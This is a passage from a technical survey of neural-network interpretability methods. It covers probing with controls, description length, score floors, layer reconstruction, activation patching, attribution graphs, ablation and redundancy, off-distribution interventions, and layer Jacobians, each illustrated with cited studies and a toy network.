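Hewitt and colleagues always used the word vectors as the baseline, but the method can also compare two layers, with layer 5 as B and layer 6 as h. The corresponding Shannon quantity is zero for complete layers, because layer 5 determines layer 6, so a positive conditional score means that layer 6 made something easier to extract. At a single token position, a positive score may also mean that attention brought in information from other positions. Swapping the two layers measures what became harder to extract. For example, for the second coin in the toy network, a probe with its weights capped at 10 gets about 0.93 bits more from the inputs and hidden layer together than from the hidden layer alone.

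### How powerful the probe should be

A powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network has computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag. Nothing in the model's training depended on these tags, so a probe could only predict them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

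On ELMo's first recurrent layer, a linear probe labelled parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and random tags with 71.2%. The difference, called selectivity, was 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, which suggests a much greater capacity to memorise with little gain in part-of-speech accuracy. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered part-of-speech accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

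Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, drew the opposite conclusion. The entropy of the labels minus a probe's cross-entropy is a lower bound on mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. They therefore recommend estimating mutual information with the most accurate probe available, however complex. They also accept the awkward consequence that, if every sentence produces different activations in BERT, a widely studied transformer, those activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself.

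They could still measure how much context adds to word identity. Their estimates for parts of speech were higher for BERT than for a context-free control in only five of the 11 languages. For grammatical relations between words, BERT held at most 12% more information than the control.

*Pareto Probing* (2020) agrees that optimising for accuracy alone reveals something about the sentence but nothing about the representation. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that probing should not aim at mutual information. This seems the better conclusion for questions about flow between layers, because the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input, so what a linear probe can extract is closer to what that layer can readily use. The two camps largely agree on how to choose a probe. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, show that control tasks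 and the context-free controls of Pimentel and colleagues have the same error, apart from irrelevant terms, and mostly select the same probes.

Control tasks rely on the assumption that any success on random labels is due to the probe, but an activation may also help the probe memorise them by making word identity easy to read. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompting-based probe scored 74% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The control also has to match the shortcut that a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning would succeed in a patching experiment. Earlier states succeeded more often, so the obvious shortcut was position,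 and the paper's control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1.

### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much work a probe has to do as well as how accurate it becomes. They imagine that Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In the version they call online coding:

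1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any compression.
2. Alice and Bob each train an identical probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. They retrain on everything sent and continue with larger blocks until Bob has all the labels.

The total is the description length, which is short if the probe predicts well after seeing little data. A second version, which directly counts the information in the probe's weights, gave similar results.

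Voita and Titov compared real and random part-of-speech tags on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Description length, real tags (kilobits) | Description length, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First recurrent | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second recurrent | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

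On the word vectors, the probe predicted random tags more accurately than real ones, but the random tags' description length, the number of bits needed to send them, was 75% greater. On the first recurrent layer, accuracy differed by less than six points, while description length differed fivefold. Description length was also stable across ten probe settings, but accuracy varied.

The proposed remedies can rank layers differently. With Hewitt and Liang's linear probe, selectivity is higher for ELMo's second recurrent layer than for its first (31.4 points versus 26.0), but the description length of the real tags is shorter for the first. This is probably because word identity is harder to read from the second layer, which lowers the control score without adding grammatical information. Conditional probing addresses this more directly by giving word identity to both probes. Description length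 instead shows how quickly a probe could learn to extract something, though it still requires choosing a probe family.

### Floors and ceilings

Even with a sensible probe, a score has no fixed meaning. An R² of 0.6 is unimpressive if the raw input already gives 0.6 and remarkable if nothing could exceed 0.65. In October 2026, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposed comparing every score with a floor, the best R² achievable from some simple part of the input, and a ceiling, the best achievable from all of it. The gap between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

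U = (R² of probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg tested this on small transformers that combine the results of several studies into one estimate. The input gives each study's result and its sampling error, but not how much the true effect varies between studies. The transformer must estimate this variation to weight the studies correctly, and the probe is used to recover the total weight. The floor is how well the sampling errors alone predict this weight.

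When the test data shifted towards studies dominated by sampling error, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 and the transformer's prediction error rose at least twelvefold. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the share of headroom recovered went from 78% to 82%. The data had become less informative, but the transformer still extracted about the same share of the available information, so the lower R² and higher error did not mean that the representation had broken down. Conditional probing alone would not have shown this, because the gain over the sampling errors fell from 0.58 to 0.31.

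Garg then calculated floors for four well-known sets of probes. For the coordinates of places around the world, short letter sequences in the place names gave an R² of 0.61, but probes on the language model Llama-2 closed well over half of the gap between that floor and a perfect score. For places in New York City, the published scores of 0.22 and 0.36 did not exceed the floor of 0.33 by more than its margin of error. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status scored 94–98%, but a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation scored 92–98%. Probes for truth, trained on comparisons of numbers, classified statements about Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy, while a text-only classifier was at chance.

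The fourth case was Othello-GPT, a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty reached 74%, below the 80% floor obtained from who had placed each disc, ignoring later flips. A linear probe for whether a disc belonged to the current player or the opponent reached 99%, against a floor of 81%. The network therefore represents the flips, but it encodes each disc's owner relative to whose turn it is.

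These floors are useful but have two limitations. Garg fitted them with a mixture of linear and nonlinear readers, so a linear probe can fall below the floor because it is a weaker reader, even when the activation isn't missing any information. The floor also depends on which parts of the input count as simple, and that is a judgement about the question being asked. Garg recommends stating that choice before looking at the scores.

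### Reconstructing a layer's own input

All the probes so far need someone to choose a property. Spiridonov and colleagues avoided this in October 2026 by using each layer's own input as the target. If a decoder can rebuild a layer's input from its output, the layer preserved that input in usable form.

They studied nine image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These are convolutional networks, in which each layer applies the same filters to small patches of its input. For each layer, they took one patch from each of 40,000 training images and 8,000 validation images. They passed each patch through the layer's filters, normalisation and activation function, then fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct it. Recoverability is the R² on the validation patches:

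R² = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the patches).

Working with patches keeps the decoder small even when a layer's full output is huge. Taking more patches from fewer images changed R² by at most about 0.01.

Among layers whose filters cover more than one pixel, recoverability started near 1.0 in seven of the nine networks and ended between 0.1 and 0.4. MobileNetV2 fell only to 0.66, and EfficientNet-B0 rose from 0.49 to 0.79 between the last two of these layers. Each score describes a single layer, so a value of 0.3 near the end does not mean that 30% of the original image survives. In a ResNet, a skip connection carries each block's input around its convolutions, so information that one convolution discards may still reach later layers.

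A layer with fewer output channels than its input has dimensions must discard something, but patches often vary along far fewer directions than they have dimensions. Spiridonov and colleagues therefore counted the principal components (perpendicular directions of greatest variation) needed to explain 98% of the patches' variance, then divided that count by the number of output channels to get a ratio they call effective compression. Layers with a ratio below 1 had an R² near 1 at any depth, so depth was not the main explanation.

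Four layers in ResNet50 all have 1,152 input dimensions and 128 output channels, but their recoverability was 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. Their effective compression was 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, so the second layer had both the lowest compression and the highest recoverability. Across the architectures, the rank correlation between effective compression and recoverability ranged from −0.55 to −0.91. In VGG16, where one type of layer repeats throughout, depth correlated with recoverability at least as strongly (−0.97). In ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, which alternate between layer types, the correlations with depth were only −0.28 and −0.18 and were not statistically significant.

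#### How much is due to training

To separate the effects of training and architecture, the team replaced each layer's weights with random ones, kept the same incoming patches, and fitted a new decoder. The trained layers were on average slightly less recoverable than the random ones in 10 of 13 networks (the original nine, plus two architectures each trained on two smaller datasets). The average differences ranged from −0.103 to +0.039. Most of the fall in recoverability therefore comes from the layers' shapes and the patches that reach them, although earlier trained layers produced those patches.

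A small average can result from larger effects that cancel out. The team looked for such effects by copying one property at a time from the trained layer to the random one. A weight matrix stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions, called singular vectors, by factors called singular values.

- Copying the trained singular vectors raised recoverability in 11 of the 13 networks.
- Copying the trained singular values lowered it in all 13.
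- Matching how often each output channel is active also lowered it in all 13.
- Copying the scale and shift of the normalisation step lowered it in 9 of the 10 networks that have one.

In ResNet50 the first three effects were +0.035, −0.021 and −0.022, and the net effect of training was −0.003. Trained filters seem to point in directions that preserve the input well but to weight those directions unevenly. No single property accounted for the effect of training in every network, and the experiments did not test interactions between properties.

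#### Decoder size and Shannon information

Using a linear decoder raises the capacity problem again. Spiridonov and colleagues added a nonlinear part to the decoder and widened it in steps. They had decided in advance that at least 80% of the tested layers should stop improving by the last step and at least 90% should show little ability to fit shuffled targets, but only 63% and 58% did. For layers that really compress, the reported R² is therefore a lower bound that a larger decoder would raise. Comparisons between trained and random layers were more stable, with the same sign in 18 of 20 cases and a median change of 0.010. The team considers effects below about 0.01 too small to trust, and the average effect of training falls below that level in four of the nine ImageNet networks.

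They also compared recoverability with exact Shannon information, using black-and-white patches of nine pixels and noisy encoders. Across encoders, the two had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the best possible decoder and 0.85 with a linear one. Agreement was weakest in the most important comparison, between trained and random encoders. When the trained encoders had learned a classification task, linear recoverability and Shannon information ranked the two encoders the same way in only 68% of pairs. In the Gaussian models of ResNet18 layers, the two measures disagreed in 6 of 16 comparisons between trained and random filters, as trained filters sometimes carried less information but allowed better reconstruction.

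The toy network shows how much R² and information measured in bits can disagree. A decoder from the output to the hidden layer recovers the first coin exactly and nothing about the second, so one of the two bits is lost. R² is still 0.9999, because the second coin contributes only 0.0001 of the hidden layer's total variance of 1.0001.

### Information that a network never uses

A high probe score on fresh data shows that a probe of that kind can extract the property from the layer, for inputs like those in the test. Comparing the score with a floor or an earlier layer's score can show whether the network made the property easier to extract. A low score shows only that this kind of probe failed, as the capped probe does with the second coin. None of these results shows that the network uses the property, and testing that requires an intervention. For example, an unrestricted linear probe recovers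 the second coin perfectly, although the toy network's output does not depend on it.

Large models contain a lot of information that their current task does not require. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked vision-language models whether a particular object was in a picture. Probes on the residual stream recovered the colours, sizes and materials of other objects in the scene almost perfectly. That information may still be useful for a different question, so it is unused only with respect to a particular output. A model can also fail to use information it needs. In one task in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 74% of the trials that the model answered wrongly.

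*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studies a task whose relevant variables are known. Two-layer transformers were trained on nested brackets, where each closing bracket has to match the most recent open one. Probes could read how deeply nested each position was, but erasing the directions they used from the residual stream barely affected the model's accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random connection. Further tests showed that the erased directions help determine where attention goes, so the small effect of erasing them doesn't show that depth is unused.

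Even when a probe finds a direction that affects the model's behaviour, it may rely mostly on features that have little effect on the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B. Earlier work had linked the probe's direction to the model's behaviour. They split the activations into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 features that appeared in both rankings flipped 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that appeared only in the probe's ranking flipped 6%, and removing 16 random features flipped 1%. Yet the probe-only features shifted the probe's output about five times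 as much as the shared ones.

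## Causal influence: changing one layer and watching the next

In the toy network, changing h2 has no effect on the output, while changing h1 from +1 to −1 moves the output by about 2. Interventions like these can show what a network uses, but their results depend on the value the experimenter chooses and on how the rest of the network responds.

### Information flow by intervention

Ay and Polani define the information flow from variables U to variables V by means of an imagined experiment. The experimenter draws a value u from U's usual distribution, sets U to that value regardless of what normally determines it, and lets everything downstream run. The flow is the mutual information between the setting and the resulting V:

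I(U→V) = Σ_u p(u) Σ_v p(v|do(u)) log₂ [ p(v|do(u)) / Σ_u′ p(u′) p(v|do(u′)) ],

where do(u) marks a value that the experimenter has imposed. If the setting never affects V, the fraction is always 1 and the flow is zero. *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation* (2021) uses this quantity to measure how strongly a learned representation influences a classifier's output.

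In the earlier example, X and Y both copy a coin toss, so they share one bit with no flow between them. Suppose that Z copies X. X alone determines Z, but the conditional mutual information I(X;Z|Y) is zero because anyone who knows Y already knows X. If the experimenter holds Y fixed and sets X, then Z follows X and the flow is one bit. Ay and Polani then alter Z so that it copies X only when X and Y agree, and otherwise takes a random value. X and Y always agree in normal operation, so recordings of the two systems would look identical, but the flow in the altered system is only 0.31 bits.

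The definition is less useful for whole layers. Ay and Polani show that in a simple chain, where each variable depends only on the one before it, information flow equals ordinary mutual information. The layers of a feedforward network form such a chain, so the flow from one whole layer to the next is again either infinite or equal to the entropy of the dataset. The two measures can differ for parts of layers, because those parts can have a common cause. Even there, a result in bits doesn't reflect the size of an effect, so even a tiny nonzero weight on h2 would raise its flow to the output from zero to one bit.

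Ay later proposed a measure that requires knowledge of the mechanism but no intervention. It groups values of X that have the same effect on the mechanism's output for every setting of the other inputs, and counts only the information carried by which group X falls in. If Z copies Y and X is merely correlated with Y, all values of X fall into one group and the measure is zero. A trained network's mechanism is fully known, so the measure can be computed in principle, but even a tiny weight on X would split that group.

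*Quantifying causal influences* (2012) proposes postulates that a measure of causal strength should satisfy and argues that information flow violates them on graphs with three or fewer nodes. It instead proposes corrupting one connection and measuring how far the resulting distribution moves from the original.

### Effective information: flooding a layer with noise

Both kinds of flow depend on the inputs that a network happens to receive. Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, wanted a measure of the connections themselves. They replaced the natural activations of a layer L₁ with noise of maximum entropy and measured what reached the next layer, L₂:

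EI = I(L₁;L₂) under do(L₁ = maximum-entropy noise).

To measure the effective information (EI), they divided each neuron's range into equal bins, set all the neurons in L₁ to independent random values ten million times, and computed the mutual information between the binned states of the two layers.

For a single connection, effective information (EI) rises with the weight, peaks, and then falls if the activation function saturates. The peak is at a weight of e (about 2.7) for a sigmoid neuron and about 1.3 for a tanh neuron, so the largest weights are not necessarily the most informative. When several connections meet at one neuron, their effects interfere. Marrow and colleagues sum the information that each connection would carry alone, call this sum "sensitivity", and define "degeneracy" as sensitivity minus EI.

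The researchers followed small classifiers through training, with three runs per condition. EI changed most while the loss was falling fastest and was roughly flat once the networks were overfitting. When they added hidden layers that did not improve accuracy, the sensitivity and degeneracy of those layers hardly changed. These results come from networks with five or six neurons per hidden layer. To keep the calculation feasible, the researchers had to shrink the MNIST images to 5×5 pixels and drop half the digits.

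Marrow and colleagues argue that EI converges to a finite value, but this holds only when the number of bins is fixed, and the height of the curve still depends on that number.

The noise can also put the layer in states that it may never enter on natural inputs. In the toy network, h1 sends one bit to the output on natural inputs. With noise spread evenly between −1 and +1 and eight bins per neuron, it sends about 1.5 bits, because the noise reaches the steep part of the tanh curve, which natural inputs don't reach. Effective information therefore describes how much a layer could transmit, which may differ from how much it transmits on natural inputs.

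### Activation patching

Researchers who study large models usually give up on bits and measure how far an output moves. Their basic experiment is activation patching, which *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates with two prompts:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris". Save the activations.
2. Run it on a target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
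3. Run the target prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and token position with the saved one. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the outputs. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the activation was enough to produce that shift in the new context.

A common output metric M is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", where a logit is the score that a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. Researchers often rescale the result as

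(M_patched − M_target) / (M_source − M_target),

so that 0 means no effect and 1 means that the patch fully reproduces the source run. They repeat the experiment across layers, positions and pairs of prompts, or estimate the results from gradients to save computation.

The choice of prompts limits what patching can find. Both prompts ask for a city, so an activation that encodes "the answer is a city" has nearly the same value in each run, and swapping it has little effect even if the model relies on it. Patching also can't locate the relevant information if it replaces the whole residual stream at every position, because that reproduces the source output exactly.

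A patch's effect also depends on the rest of the model. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and Mueller (2026) show that the standard patching score contains interaction effects, which reflect how a component's influence changes with the state of other components. These effects grow with the distance between the original and replacement activations and are negligible where the model is nearly linear between them. In a well-studied GPT-2 circuit, the interactions hid some components and inflated the importance of others. A single successful patch is therefore weak evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking that patching restores a behaviour, that ablation (removing a component, for example by setting its output to zero) destroys it, and that the effects carry over to new examples.

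### Patching a path and blocking attention

Ordinary patching measures everything that a component does downstream. Path patching isolates the effect of one component, A, on the output through another, B:

1. Run both prompts and save every component's output.
2. Rebuild B's input for the target prompt, but subtract A's own contribution and add A's contribution from the source prompt. Keep all other contributions at their target values.
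3. Compute B's output from this altered input.
4. Run the target prompt with that output in place of B's usual one, let the later components respond, and measure M.

If the metric changes, the direct connection from A to B carries information that affects it. The residual stream makes this test easy to run because an experimenter can swap individual contributions to the stream one at a time. But testing all pairs takes a lot of compute because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

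Attention knockout blocks attention from one token position to another instead of replacing the information passed between them. Attention computes a score for each earlier position and converts the scores into weights with a softmax. Setting a score to minus infinity makes its weight zero, so the later position receives no information from the earlier one through attention at that layer. Mor Geva and colleagues introduced the technique to trace how language models recall facts. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) reports the relative change in the probability of the correct token after a knockout, and extends the method to Mamba models, which do not normally compute an attention matrix.

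Blocking access to certain positions at different layers can show when information moves. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies how a trigger in the prompt affects a model's output language. When the researchers blocked access to the trigger's positions layer by layer, layers 0 and 17 proved critical. By layer 17, attention had written the trigger information into the residual stream at other positions, so blocking the original positions after that was too late.

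Experimenters can also measure how blocking attention affects the usable information in later layers, even if the model's answer does not change. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) examines multimodal models that process an image as a grid of patches. For one class of object at a time, the researchers blocked all attention from image tokens to the tokens the model had assigned to that class. They then used a linear probe at every layer to measure how well the remaining activations separated the objects.

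### Tracing routes through a whole network

Interventions test one connection or group of connections at a time. Route-tracing methods score every connection at once and follow those with large scores back from the output, so the routes they find depend on what the score measures.

Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed attention rollout in 2020. It averages each layer's matrix of attention weights with the identity matrix, to account for the residual connection, and multiplies the results across layers. The product estimates how much each input token contributes to each later position. But an attention weight measures only how much one position reads from another, and the vector it reads may be tiny or irrelevant.

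Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita addressed this in 2024 with information flow routes. They split each updated vector y into the contributions z that add up to it, and scored each contribution by how much closer it brings the sum to y:

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁, 0),

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing by the total gives each edge its share. Starting from the predicted token, the method works backwards and keeps edges above a threshold, so it needs only one forward pass and no second prompt.

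*InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025), a visualisation tool, uses a simpler rule that splits the flow in proportion to vector length. An attention block's share is the length of the vector it adds, divided by the sum of that length and the incoming stream's length. Length can be misleading. In the toy network, h2 would get about 1% of the flow by this rule. If we made h2 a hundred times larger, it would get half, although the output would still not depend on it.

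Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, account for the output by multiplying each attention weight by the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. They take absolute values, so the score does not show whether a weight supports or opposes the output, and pool the scores over steps of the model's written reasoning. In wrong answers, early layers depended mostly on the current step, and late layers stopped depending on earlier reasoning sooner than in correct answers. An intervention raised accuracy in all the models tested by keeping some attention on earlier text and carrying a summary of each step into the next. This suggests that access to earlier text matters, but it does not validate the individual scores.

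#### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) presents attribution graphs that connect features instead of whole blocks or token positions. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate a model's MLP blocks using units that are rarely active. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, which makes the graph readable.

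For a given prompt, they freeze the attention patterns and the divisors in the rescaling steps at their actual values. The direct influence of one feature on another is then linear, and the edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is the derivative of t's input with respect to a_s along all direct linear paths. The weights of the edges into t add up to its total input, before its activation function. Stopping there avoids the problem of a flat activation function. In the toy network, the edge from h1 to the output neuron would have a weight of 5·h1, or ±5, although the gradient of y is almost zero. The edge from h2 would have zero weight.

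The transcoder reproduces the MLP blocks imperfectly. When the largest transcoder replaced all the MLP blocks in an 18-layer model, the top next token stayed the same for 50% of test prompts. For the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part of each MLP output as an error node, so that the reconstruction matches the original model exactly on the prompt under study. Because identical outputs do not guarantee identical mechanisms, they also perturbed features in the original model. The effects were generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

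Because attention is frozen, the graph doesn't show how words affect where the model attends. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows routes from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, but "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where attention goes. Pruning also removes detail, typically cutting the number of nodes tenfold and lowering the explained share of behaviour by 20%.

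### Attribution aimed at a probe

An attribution graph can end at any number computed inside the model, including a probe's score. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. Each probe's direction was the difference between the average activations of positive and negative examples. For each concept, they chose a layer where the average score of positive examples rose steeply. They then built two graphs per prompt, one ending at the probe score at that layer and the other at the next token's logit.

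They ablated features that appeared only in the probe's graph, only in the token's graph, or in both. For Gemma-2-2B, the table gives the change in probe score, followed by the share of prompts for which the top next-token prediction changed.

| Concept | Original probe score | Probe graph only | Token graph only | Both graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.52 | −61.24; 0% | −0.70; 100% | −66.02; 38% |
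| Sentiment | 28.31 | −40.42; 0% | +0.39; 100% | −27.74; 30% |
| Reasoning | −21.44 | +5.05; 0% | +0.53; 92% | +10.20; 17% |
| Truthfulness | 41.87 | −12.03; 25% | −0.03; 100% | −38.94; 67% |

The reasoning probe's scores were negative on the test prompts, so a positive change there means a weaker signal.

Palit and colleagues conclude that separate circuits encode a concept and generate the output. Their ablations show that some features support a probe's score without affecting the immediate answer. But the comparison leaves out the features that belong to both graphs, and those had a large effect on both measures, especially for truthfulness. The token-only sets were also 1.8 to 4.2 times as large as the probe-only sets, and neither was compared with random sets of the same size. The results were weaker in Llama-3.2-1B, where the truthfulness probe was only 55% accurate and ablating the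 probe-only features left its score unchanged.

The graphs may be more useful for finding out what a probe responds to, which its accuracy alone would not reveal. Much of the toxicity score came from two first-layer features that fire on insults and expletives. The most informative sentiment feature fired almost equally on positive and negative reviews, so it seems to detect the type of text. One feature in the truthfulness graphs responded to place names, probably because many false statements in the dataset put a city in the wrong country.

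### Redundant copies and compensation

Ablation can make an important component look useless if another component holds the same information. Suppose the toy network had a second copy of the first coin, c = x1, and computed y = tanh(5·(h1 + c)). Setting either copy to zero would change the output by less than 0.0001, because the other copy would keep tanh on its flat part. Setting both to zero would make the output zero. An experimenter who zeroed one copy at a time would conclude that neither matters. Flipping the sign of one copy instead would cancel the other and make the output zero, so the choice of replacement can hide or expose the redundancy.

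Real models contain similar arrangements. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the correct name is "Mary". Attention heads are units that run in parallel in an attention block. Earlier work had identified three that write the correct name to the output, and eight backup heads. The model normally prefers the correct name to the competing one by 2.57 logits. Removing the three main heads changed this margin by only 0.28. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

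Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model, even to someone who has its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it. Their solution is to ablate each candidate twice, once with the main heads S present and once with them removed:

score(u) = E(effect of removing u after S) − E(effect of removing u alone),

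where E measures the size of the change in the model's output. A backup's effect grows once the main heads are gone.

They applied this to the model's other 141 heads. On a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, the method scored 0.941 at separating the known backups from the rest, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, they removed other sets of three heads that caused similar damage, and the score fell to about 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general. The method requires knowing the main heads in advance.

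Whether these components are really dormant is disputed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of them are counterweights, which oppose the main signal all the time. Removing the main signal also removes the opposition to it, and this looks like a backup switching on. To test the idea, they varied the signal gradually. They used pairs of true and false statements and, in each of four models, one or two neurons that carried more than half of the model's verdict. They set these neurons to a dose λ, where +1 is the normal value, −1 the value from the opposite statement, and 0 the midpoint. A backup that switches on should stay flat and then rise, while a counterweight should follow a straight line:

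contribution of component r = own_r + γ_r·λ, with γ_r negative.

Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 downstream components. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to the responses at three doses predicted the responses at two others with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In the GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in those components. The proportions may not apply to other parts of a model, because the 81 components were chosen for having weights that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity.

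Compensation may have several sources at once. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured 0.97 logits of repair after ablating ten heads in GPT-2 XL. Of this, 0.51 came from changes in other heads and MLP blocks. The rest came from heads that normally suppress the predicted token and from the final rescaling step. Whatever the source, a single ablation underestimates what the component did in the intact model. Graded doses and joint ablations give a more complete answer, but the number of combinations grows very quickly.

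### Replacement values a network never meets

An intervention can also put a network into a state that no input produces. Setting h1 to zero in the toy network gives an output of zero, which never occurs in normal operation. Replacing h1 with its average does the same, because the average of +1 and −1 is zero. Replacing h1 with its value from another input avoids the problem here, since all four combinations of h1 and h2 occur naturally.

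Swapping activations can still move them outside their natural distribution. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of activations that fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of one point on the disc's edge with the second coordinate of another can produce a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues found that three common intervention methods moved activations away from their natural distribution in language models. This is harmless if the shift has no effect on later layers, but if it activates a pathway that the model never normally uses, the experiment may give the expected answer by the wrong mechanism.

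One response is to flag patched activations that lie far from a component's normal activations. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) measures this with the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much the activations vary in each direction. By default it flags distances above 2, and treats a flagged patch as harmful if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between outputs. Both rules seem too crude. A typical point in a d-dimensional Gaussian distribution is about √d from the centre by this measure, so a threshold of 2 would flag almost every normal activation of a wide component. The 10% rule also doesn't identify which pathway produced the effect.

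Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested such detectors on 1.4 million interventions by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could turn on under unnatural activations. Switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. On one task, predicting "he" or "she", the distance to the nearest natural activation did worse than chance at identifying successful interventions that relied on a hidden pathway, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46. Mahalanobis distance performed inconsistently across models and tasks.

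Liu and Chen's alternative is to rerun the model after the intervention while keeping every later neuron within the range seen in natural runs with the same output, then measure how much of the decision disappears. This test scored at least 0.82 for every model when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, which is close to what it was designed to detect. The score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when each neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural. Comparing whole patterns of activity helped in only some of these cases.

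The risk was greatest for interventions that use training to find an effective direction. One such method, distributed alignment search, learns a direction along which swapping activations produces the desired answer. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly from those pathways. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%.

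Unmodified models gave more reassuring results. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, but only when the search had to avoid the direction the model normally uses.

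## Layer Jacobians: how small disturbances grow or shrink with depth

The result of a patch depends on the replacement value the experimenter picks. A Jacobian avoids that choice because one matrix describes the effect of every sufficiently small change to an activation. Researchers can follow a disturbance through a whole network by multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers. In trained language models, almost all the change that reaches the last layer appears to lie along a few directions, but this doesn't imply that only a few features reach that layer.

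### From one layer to the whole stack

If the residual stream enters layer ℓ as h_ℓ and leaves it as h_{ℓ+1}, the layer's Jacobian is J_ℓ = ∂h_{ℓ+1}/∂h_ℓ. A small disturbance δ on the way in becomes J_ℓδ on the way out. Because the layer adds its result to the stream,

J_ℓ = I + R_ℓ,

where the identity matrix I passes the disturbance through unchanged and R_ℓ is the Jacobian of whatever the layer adds.

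For the stack from layer ℓ to the last layer, L, the chain rule gives the product

P_ℓ = J_L ··· J_{ℓ+1} J_ℓ,

with each Jacobian taken at the activation that the forward pass reached. Multiplying out two layers gives (I + R₂)(I + R₁) = I + R₁ + R₂ + R₂R₁, so a disturbance can bypass both layers' computations, go through either one, or go through both.

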